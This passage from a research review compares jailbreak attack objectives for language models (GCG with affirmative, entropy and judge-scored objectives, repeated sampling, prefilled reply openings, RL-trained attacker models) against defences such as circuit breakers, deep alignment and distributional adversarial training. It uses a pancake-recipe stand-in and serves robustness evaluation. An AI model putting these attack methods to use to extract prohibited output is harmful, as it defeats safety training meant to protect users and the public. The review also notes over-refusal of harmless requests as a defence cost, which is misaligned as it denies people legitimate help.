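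| Llama 3.1 8B, 250 steps | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 5 steps | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 250 steps | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

After 250 steps, the affirmative objective did better than the entropy objective on both models with one reply. With fifty replies, the entropy objective was slightly ahead on Llama and still behind on Gemma. Drawing more replies therefore removed much of the entropy objective's disadvantage but did not make it clearly better.

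The entropy objective had its clearest advantage after only five steps, when it led by 18 points on Llama and 12 on Gemma at fifty replies. With further optimisation on Gemma, ASR@50 rose from 0.56 to 0.79, while ASR@1 fell from 0.11 to 0.06. That fall is only five requests and may be chance, but one would expect it from an objective that makes an opening less likely when it becomes too common. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting a search with the entropy objective and finishing with the affirmative one, which would use each where it did better.

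The affirmative objective also gained a lot from repeated sampling. On Llama, sampling fifty replies instead of one more than doubled its success rate. The replies therefore still varied considerably between refusing and answering after the search, which means these attacks stopped well short of the zero-entropy optimum.

If the entropy attack on Gemma had worked 6% of the time on every request, its ASR@50 would have been 0.95. The measured value was 0.79, so the attack must have worked more often on some requests than on others.

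Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Elsewhere in the paper, Beyer and colleagues report an ASR@50 for ordinary GCG of 0.65 on Llama and 0.73 on Gemma, both 14 points lower than those in the table. That gap is larger than the difference between the two objectives at fifty replies after 250 steps.

### Why a higher temperature is a poor substitute

Raising the temperature also makes replies more varied and requires no search. Beyer and colleagues tested this by sending requests without attack text.

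| Model and temperature | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The higher temperature made no difference with one reply and helped only with a hundred or more replies. On Llama, success peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and dropped sharply at higher temperatures as the text became incoherent.

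Temperature adds randomness at every token, whereas the entropy objective adds it only at the first. If a high temperature gives each token a 1% chance of derailing the text, a 200-token recipe has an 87% chance of going wrong. A model that picks an unusual first word and then writes normally doesn't have this problem.

In their main comparison on Llama, Beyer and colleagues report an ASR@50 of 0.46 for plain sampling and 0.84 for the entropy objective. Even 1,000 plain replies reached only 0.65. Per reply, the optimised prompt is clearly better, but the comparison excludes the computation needed to find it. They estimate that one GCG step on this model takes about as much computation as 92 replies, so 250 steps take as much as roughly 23,000. The experiment doesn't show what success rate plain sampling would reach with that much computation.

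Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied how temperature affects refusals on a larger set of plain requests. He gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled replies using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

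Compliance did not rise on average when refusals were less stable. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, perhaps because the less coherent replies engaged less with the request. Some of the instability also comes from the judge and the hardware. Replies should never change under greedy decoding (temperature 0), yet the labels of 81 requests did change on Qwen 2.5. At least nine of these changed only because the judge was inconsistent.

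The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. Among those about copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the requests about self-harm were unstable. Drawing more replies to plain requests should therefore raise success mostly where the model's replies already vary, and a benchmark with many copyright requests could make a model look unusually vulnerable to repeated sampling.

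### Model rankings at one reply and at fifty

The number of replies can also change which model looks safer. Under ordinary GCG, Gemma 3 1B had a lower success rate than Llama 3.1 8B with one reply (0.25 against 0.32) but a higher rate with fifty (0.73 against 0.65). The affirmative results in the earlier table show the same reversal, which makes it more credible even though the two sets of figures do not match.

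Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe failures. However, only GCG gave a clear reversal among the five attacks they compared. BEAST, another automated search for attack text, had the lower success rate against Gemma at both one and fifty replies. The entropy objective didn't reverse the order either. A ranking of models therefore depends on the attack and its objective as well as on the number of replies.

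### What optimisation changes in the replies

Beyer and colleagues scored many sampled replies with the StrongREJECT judge throughout each search to see how an attack affects the whole distribution. The scores fell into roughly three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1, compliant replies that were incomplete or irrelevant scored about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. For the pancake model, the middle group would contain replies such as "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" followed by a paragraph on the history of breakfast.

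The chance of a harmful reply is the product of two parts:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{not refused}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{not refused})$$

On the undefended models, the GCG search made refusals rarer, but a reply that complied was about as likely to be harmful at the end of the search as at the start.

This helps to explain why repeated sampling competes so well with optimisation. Suppose 40% of the pancake model's non-refusals contain a real recipe, and a search raises the share of replies that are non-refusals from 10% to 60%. The chance of getting at least one recipe rises from 4% to 24% with one reply, but only from 87% to almost 100% with fifty, because the unoptimised prompt already produces a recipe occasionally. In many of the paper's experiments, moving computation from optimisation to sampling gave more harmful output for the same total computation.

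Beyer and colleagues leave open why the second part doesn't change. They expected the affirmative objective to be the cause, which seems plausible because it rewards agreement and nothing after it. But the judged objective of Geisler and colleagues produced very similar curves, and rerunning that attack with StrongREJECT as the guiding judge didn't change the pattern.

Changing the target may do more than optimising harder for the same one. In the AdvPrefix experiments, a better-fitting opening made non-refusals much more likely to contain an answer. This is compatible with Beyer and colleagues' finding, because they followed each objective through its search, while Zhu and colleagues compared searches with different targets. The entropy objective may also make the middle group larger. By the end of its search on Llama 3.1, it produced relatively more replies with scores between 0.2 and 0.4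 than the affirmative objective did, so part of the added variety was replies of little use to an attacker.

### How judge errors grow with more replies

As with the repeated attempts in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, each extra reply is another chance for the judge to count a failure as a success. Two people checked 400 replies that StrongREJECT had scored as successes in these experiments. They found that 59% of the greedy replies were real successes, as were 54% of the sampled replies that were the only apparent success in their set. Beyer and colleagues used these rates to correct their results and found that success at fifty replies barely changed. GCG's ASR@50 on Llama, for example, fell from 0.65 to 0.62, because most sets contained several apparent successes and at least one was probably real.

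The correction has two weaknesses. First, the figures for single replies are inconsistent. Multiplying GCG's rate of 0.32 by 0.59 gives 0.19, but the corrected table lists 0.25, which implies a precision of almost 80%. Second, the correction is weaker when outputs are rigid. With three apparent successes and a precision of 54%, the chance that at least one is real is 90% if the judge's errors are independent. If the three replies are copies of the same parody of a recipe, the judge is wrong about all of them or none, and the chance stays at 54%. Many apparent successes therefore give less protection against a mistaken judge when the replies are similar.

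### Training for success makes attack prompts alike

Several studies from 2026 report both the success and the diversity of attack prompts, rather than of replies. They train one language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make another model, the defender, comply. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker with a method called GRPO. The attacker writes a group of prompts for each request, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The attacks became highly effective, but the prompts tended to become alike. Two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem.

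Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity in three training runs that rewarded only success. The measure was the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request. By the end of training, this distance had fallen to 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's, while success on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

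Some of the lost distance comes from longer prompts, because embeddings of longer texts tend to be closer together. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the attackers kept 68% to 72% of the distance. The narrowing may also be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the tests used only 26 requests and he decided when to stop training after seeing interim results.

A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three ways of training the attacker. In the first, the defender learned from the attacks. In the second, the defender stayed fixed. In the third, the defender learned from the attacks again, but the attacker changed more slowly. Success here is the share of all test prompts that worked on the original defender.

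| | Learning defender | Fixed defender | Slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 100% |
| Success after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Diversity kept after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Success after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Diversity kept when success was 50–60% | 87% | 64% | 71% |

Success rose and diversity fell in every run, but the last row shows that attackers with similar success lost different amounts of diversity. One had kept 87% of its diversity and another only 64%. Each kind of training was run only once, and each value in that row averages at most four measurements, so the ordering may not replicate.

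The attackers also lost a lot of variety for a small gain in success. Late in the run with a learning defender, over 80% of the training prompts began with the same four words. These prompts succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. If those rates stayed the same, an even mix would succeed 57% of the time, five points less than using the common opening every time. Training that rewards only success keeps favouring the more successful prompts, even if their advantage is small.

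The narrowing may have made individual prompts more reliable more than it increased the number of requests for which at least one prompt worked. After eight updates against the learning defender, when the prompts were still as varied as before training, at least one of eight prompts already succeeded for 92% of requests. An attacker with eight tries per request would have gained little from the narrowing that followed.

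Comparisons between finished methods also suggest a trade-off. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that a method trained only for success had low diversity, while the most diverse earlier method succeeded on 11.0% of requests to Claude Opus 4.6 within ten tries. But other methods had higher success rates than this and moderate diversity. The methods also differ in many other ways, so diversity may not explain their success rates.

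### When a diversity reward prevents failure

The best-known case for diversity is an experiment in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), in which Casper, Lin and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that made GPT-2-xl produce toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the reply was toxic with a diversity term, which measured how far apart the prompts' embeddings were. With both parts, an average of 31% of replies were toxic over two runs, compared with under 1% without such prompts. When the researchers removed the diversity term, the prompts collapsed into repetitions of two common words and none of the replies were toxic.

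The collapse here differs from the narrowing that Tava measured because the attacker settled on a pattern that didn't work. A reward for success gives little guidance when almost every prompt fails, so a search can get stuck before it finds anything useful. Rewarding variety keeps the attacker trying new prompts. Once it has found a prompt that works, however, the variety reward discourages it from repeating that prompt, which lowers success on a single try. The entropy objective showed a similar pattern in replies, with its clearest lead after five steps.

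This explanation fits the results, but the 2023 experiment is weak evidence for it. GPT-2-xl has no safety training, and replies counted as toxic if a classifier gave them just a 10% probability of being toxic. Casper and colleagues also didn't test whether different training settings would have prevented the collapse without a diversity term.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports more mixed results. Adding a diversity term slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack goals used in training and raised it on other kinds. It also made the successful prompts more varied. But with some settings, including the ones that had worked best without the term, adding it made training collapse and success fell to very low levels, whereas in 2023 the collapse had come from removing the term.

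## What rigid attacks miss when safety training is tested

A successful attack proves that the model can be made to give a prohibited answer, but a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find a way to get it. When developers test a defence with the affirmative objective, which targets replies that begin with a set opening, the defence may block that opening and leave the model able to answer in other ways. In that case, a low success rate overstates the model's robustness.

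Let $p$ be the probability of the target opening and $a$ the total probability of other agreeing openings, with refusals taking up the rest. If $c$ and $d$ are the chances that an answer follows each kind of opening, then

$$P(\text{answer}) = p\,c + a\,d$$

Suppose developers train the pancake model to recover after "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". A recipe then follows that opening only 1% of the time, but still follows other agreeing openings 60% of the time.

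| | Prompt E | Prompt F |
|---|---|---|
| Target opening | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Other agreeing openings | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Refusals | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Exact-match loss | 0.11 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Chance of a recipe | 2% | 30% |

The search keeps prompt E, and the tester reports a success rate of about 2%. A better search would make the error worse, because raising the probability of the target opening towards 100% lowers the chance of a recipe to 1%.

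Geisler and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues expect developers to concentrate on defending against the affirmative-response objective because it is so popular. This is a prediction, but some newer models already begin with the target phrase and then fail to answer. Tests of two published defences show how far their argument holds in practice.

### Circuit breakers and deep alignment

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, intervene in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. If $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the representations of a harmful text before and after training, the training reduces

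$$\max\left(0, \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\right)$$

The loss reaches zero when the new representation no longer points in the old one's direction. A second term keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals. If a protected pancake model starts to write a recipe, its internal state should no longer let it finish, and the reply should break down or turn into a refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack because it targets harmful content instead of particular prompts.

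Deep alignment, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trains the model to recover after a bad start. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply $h$, and a refusal $r$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{deep}} = -\ln P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it is a random number up to 100. An example for the pancake model might read "Step 1: Whisk the flour I can't share pancake recipes." No person would write this, so normal training data doesn't teach the behaviour. A second term preserves the model's answers to harmless requests.

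Both defences did well in their original tests, against GCG and against supplied openings.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B | With deep alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Supplied opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The two halves of the table use different requests and judges, so they don't show which defence is better. Neither defence lowered scores on general benchmarks much. The deep alignment paper warns that future attacks designed against the method might defeat it.

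### Circuit breakers under other objectives

Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers, using the same 200 HarmBench requests they used for undefended models. The affirmative objective succeeded on 2% of requests, while the judged objective, which scores whole replies, succeeded on 23%.

Circuit breakers look more effective when tested with the affirmative objective than with the judged one. Without them, the affirmative objective succeeded on 35% of requests and the judged one on 73%. The defence seems to stop 94% of successful attacks that use the affirmative objective but only 68% of those that use the judged one, which is still a considerable reduction.

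Part of the gap exists because the judged objective is a stronger attack on any model. Comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) accounts for this. The judged objective's odds of success were about 5 times those of the affirmative objective on the undefended model and about 15 times on the defended one. This fits the idea that the defence is especially good at blocking the affirmative objective. But the affirmative objective's 2% success rate on the defended model represents only four requests. If the true rate were 5%, which is just about compatible with four successes, the second ratio would be about 6, close to the ratio on the undefended model.

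The abstract by Geisler and colleagues reports a larger rise, from 2% to 50%. The 50% was measured only on requests where an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful replies those attacks had produced instead of a standard opening. If these requests are the 73% on which the judged objective had worked, half of them is about 37% of all requests. The fair comparison for changing only the objective is 2% against 23%.

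Keeping the exact-match loss but replacing the standard opening with AdvPrefix openings fitted to the model gave 14%. Geisler and colleagues contrast this with their 50%, but the two figures may not cover the same requests. The 14% still suggests that the standard opening misses some attacks that another opening would find, even when the search doesn't use a judge.

These rates could somewhat overstate how often the defended model produced useful harmful output, because it often began repeating itself late in its replies. The HarmBench judge accepts clear attempts, so a recipe that ends in repetition could still count as a success.

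Varying the first words did not help against this defence. Beyer and colleagues also compared the affirmative objective with the entropy objective, which spreads probability over many first tokens. They tested both on circuit breakers and on a deeply aligned Llama 2 7B, again with 100 requests.

| Defence and number of search steps | ASR@1, affirmative | ASR@1, entropy | ASR@50, affirmative | ASR@50, entropy |
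|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, 5 steps | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Circuit breakers, 250 steps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Deep alignment, 5 steps | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Deep alignment, 250 steps | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

On circuit breakers, the entropy objective did slightly worse than the affirmative one at fifty replies, though the difference of four requests out of 100 could be chance. The entropy objective may do worse because this defence responds to the harmful content after the first word, so changing that word doesn't get around it. The judged objective may do better because it receives feedback on that content. But no experiment here separates the two effects, and Geisler and colleagues used a different judge.

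### Whether deep alignment covered too few openings

The deeply aligned model looks robust when a tester samples one reply, but with fifty replies, both objectives succeed on more than half of the requests. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the training covered too narrow a range of affirmative replies. All the harmful training examples came from one adversarially fine-tuned version of the same model, while the entropy objective elicits more varied outputs.

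The affirmative objective scored 0.52 and the entropy objective scored 0.55, a difference of three requests out of 100 that could easily be chance. If the safety training failed mainly because it covered only the kind of opening the affirmative objective aims for, that objective should have done much worse than the entropy objective. Using a more varied objective therefore explains little of the failure.

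Two other findings count against the conjecture. First, the original tests of deep alignment used openings from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, while the training examples came from a fine-tuned Llama 2. The model still recovered nearly every time, so its training carried over to at least one other source of harmful replies. Second, the same model's harmful reply under the affirmative objective began with the target's "Sure", exactly the kind of opening expected.

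The conjecture could still be partly right. An attack that targets one opening doesn't always produce it, and some of the successful replies among the fifty may have started in ways the training didn't cover. To find out, researchers could sort the successful replies by opening, or retrain the model on a wider range of openings and repeat the attack.

The table suggests a different explanation. Fifty replies after a short search gave 0.04 or 0.05, and one reply after a long search gave 0.04 or less. The defence failed only when a long search was followed by fifty replies. The long search apparently made harmful replies possible for many requests, but they were still rare, so a test with a single reply almost always missed them. GCG had also succeeded more often than supplied openings in the original tests, 19.0% against 4.5%, which suggests that attack text can weaken the model's ability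 to recover as well as change how its reply begins.

The single-reply scores are too noisy to rank the two objectives. If the entropy objective's average chance of success were 1%, sampling fifty replies per request could produce at least one success on only about 40% of requests at most. Reaching 55% requires an average of at least 1.6%.

Judge errors could also have inflated the scores at fifty replies. In a pessimistic case, where each successful set from the deeply aligned model contained only one reply judged a success, the 54% precision from the human checks would reduce the model's score from 0.52 to about 0.28. That would still be seven times the single-reply score.

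### How deep the protection reaches

Training on more openings wouldn't help if the protection wears off later in the reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful text of increasing length and checked whether they then refused. After 500 tokens, a deeply aligned Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time. Deep alignment helped, but the original method had trained on no more than 100 tokens of harmful text, and the protection faded as that text grew longer.

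Their tests included one commercial system, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, which refused less than 25% of the time after they supplied the first 100 tokens of its reply. They counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so the remaining replies were not necessarily harmful. The attack also requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which ordinary users of a chat service may not be able to do.

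A model's internal states can contain a signal of harm even when its text shows no refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues reinserted the markers that open the assistant's turn partway through a reply, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 supplied tokens. On open models, a simple classifier that reads the internal states at those markers detected nearly all harmful continuations. *J-Anchor* (2026) reports that refusal weakens faster than recognition of harm as supplied tokens accumulate, and its method restores refusal during generation without further training. Such defences don't need a list of openings, but testers still have to attack them with more than one objective.

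### Whether more varied training generalises

There is good evidence that training can make models more robust to supplied openings, but less evidence that varied openings are the reason. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that this robustness appeared early in training and that refusals of harmless requests did not increase as training continued, though general capabilities declined. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that staged training suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly than standard preference training, with average suppression of 9.0 rather than 3.3 between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. The staged models also resisted supplied openings better.

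A general defence doesn't always protect against attacks that supply the start of a model's response. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. But they still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, and the paper concludes that some models may need training aimed at this attack.

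The closest match to training on varied openings is in Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. Their method mainly protects open models against attackers who edit the weights to remove refusal. One part of its loss trains the model to refuse after an agreeing opening $s$, with a new opening drawn from a pool $\Pi$ for every prompt at every step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{varied}} = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \Pi}\left[\ln P(r \mid x, s)\right]$$

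INSEP had the best average overall score among seven defences on eight models. That score combines several kinds of attack with measures of reply quality, and the method has three other loss terms. The score therefore doesn't show how much the varied openings contributed, or whether the model would recover from openings unlike those in the pool.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested variety in prompts more directly in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They used a diffusion language model to generate many requests that might have led to a given reply. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse these requests, and also trained it against small worst-case changes to its input representations. The table compares this distributional training with other defences on 100 requests. One of the five attacks also uses the diffusion model.

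| Defence | GCG | Diffusion attack | Highest rate among the other four attacks | Any of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 92% | 56% | 94% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 88% | 13% | 88% |
| MixAT, which also trains on GCG attacks | 4% | 77% | 4% | 77% |
| Distributional training | 8% | 32% | 8% | 36% |

Of the four defences, circuit breakers look best and distributional training looks worst when GCG is the only attack considered. When success by any attack counts, distributional training is best by a wide margin. The GCG score for circuit breakers is close to the 2% to 2.5% that the other papers found, so repeating the same kind of test would not have revealed the problem.

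The advantage of distributional training comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, which produces requests the same way the training does. On the other four attacks, success rates were at most 8% against distributional training and 4% against MixAT. The result therefore shows that training on varied prompts protects against new prompts from a similar source, but not that it protects against every kind of attack.

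The prompts' effectiveness mattered as well as their number. Raising the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 most effective prompts gave 78% robustness, compared with 46% for a single effective prompt and 39% for the 16 least effective. By analogy, a pool of agreeing openings should probably contain phrases that lead the model to answer, since fifty variations on "Sure" might add little.

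Distributional training also lowered compliance with harmless requests that merely look dangerous, from 66% without the defence to 46%. A model that refused all such requests would resist attacks well but be a poor assistant.

### What these results say about deployed systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. Beyer and colleagues tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest models in the work on distributional training and INSEP have 14 billion. Several of the models tested, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, are also old.

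The success rates do not measure how robust deployed frontier systems are. As Brugere and colleagues note, companies that host their own models can add input filters, rate limits and monitoring, and can withdraw a user's access. A full system may therefore block an attack that works on its underlying model. Larger models may also respond differently to the same defence. But whatever the model's size, a low success rate from one attack objective is weak evidence of robustness.

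### Testing with several objectives and many replies

A sound test runs attacks with several objectives against the defended model. At a minimum, these would include the affirmative objective, openings fitted to the model, a judged objective and one that rewards varied replies. If $y_{ioj}$ is reply $j$ to request $i$ under objective $o$, the combined success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}\text{@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{o,\;j\le k} h(y_{ioj}) > \tau\right]$$

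with the judge $h$ and threshold $\tau$ as in ASR@k. Testers should also report each objective separately, since the combined rate doesn't show which attacks worked.

An attack with four objectives and fifty replies for each gets 200 tries per request, so a single-objective attack used for comparison should also get 200. Otherwise a tester could mistake the effect of more sampling for the effect of more varied objectives. The two attacks should also use the same total computation for their searches.

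Even the combined rate is only a minimum for how vulnerable the model is. Hu and colleagues say their any-attack rate gives a lower bound on robustness, but an attack outside the set could lower robustness further. And if all fifty sampled replies to a request fail, the attack's true chance of success per reply could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The judge should differ from the one that guided the search, and people should check a sample of its verdicts, especially when a request has only one apparent success. Evaluators should also look for broken or evasive replies. Brugere and colleagues point out that a harm classifier counts incoherent and off-topic replies as safe, so a damaged model can look well defended. They measure coherence, directness, general ability and refusals of harmless requests alongside harm.

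### Training and checking on different openings

The evidence supports training models to refuse after agreeing openings that vary in wording, length and source, including openings the model itself tends to use. It also makes sense to vary how much of the answer comes before the refusal, since deep alignment weakened when that portion was longer than in training.

The test openings should come from a different source than the training openings. If a model trained to refuse pancake recipes has learned to recover after "Sure", "Of course" and "Absolutely", a fair test might start the reply with "Whisk flour, milk and eggs", which contains no agreeing phrase. Developers should also try the same openings on permitted requests, because a model that has learned to refuse whenever a reply starts with "Sure" would pass the attack test but also refuse to finish a permitted waffle recipe.
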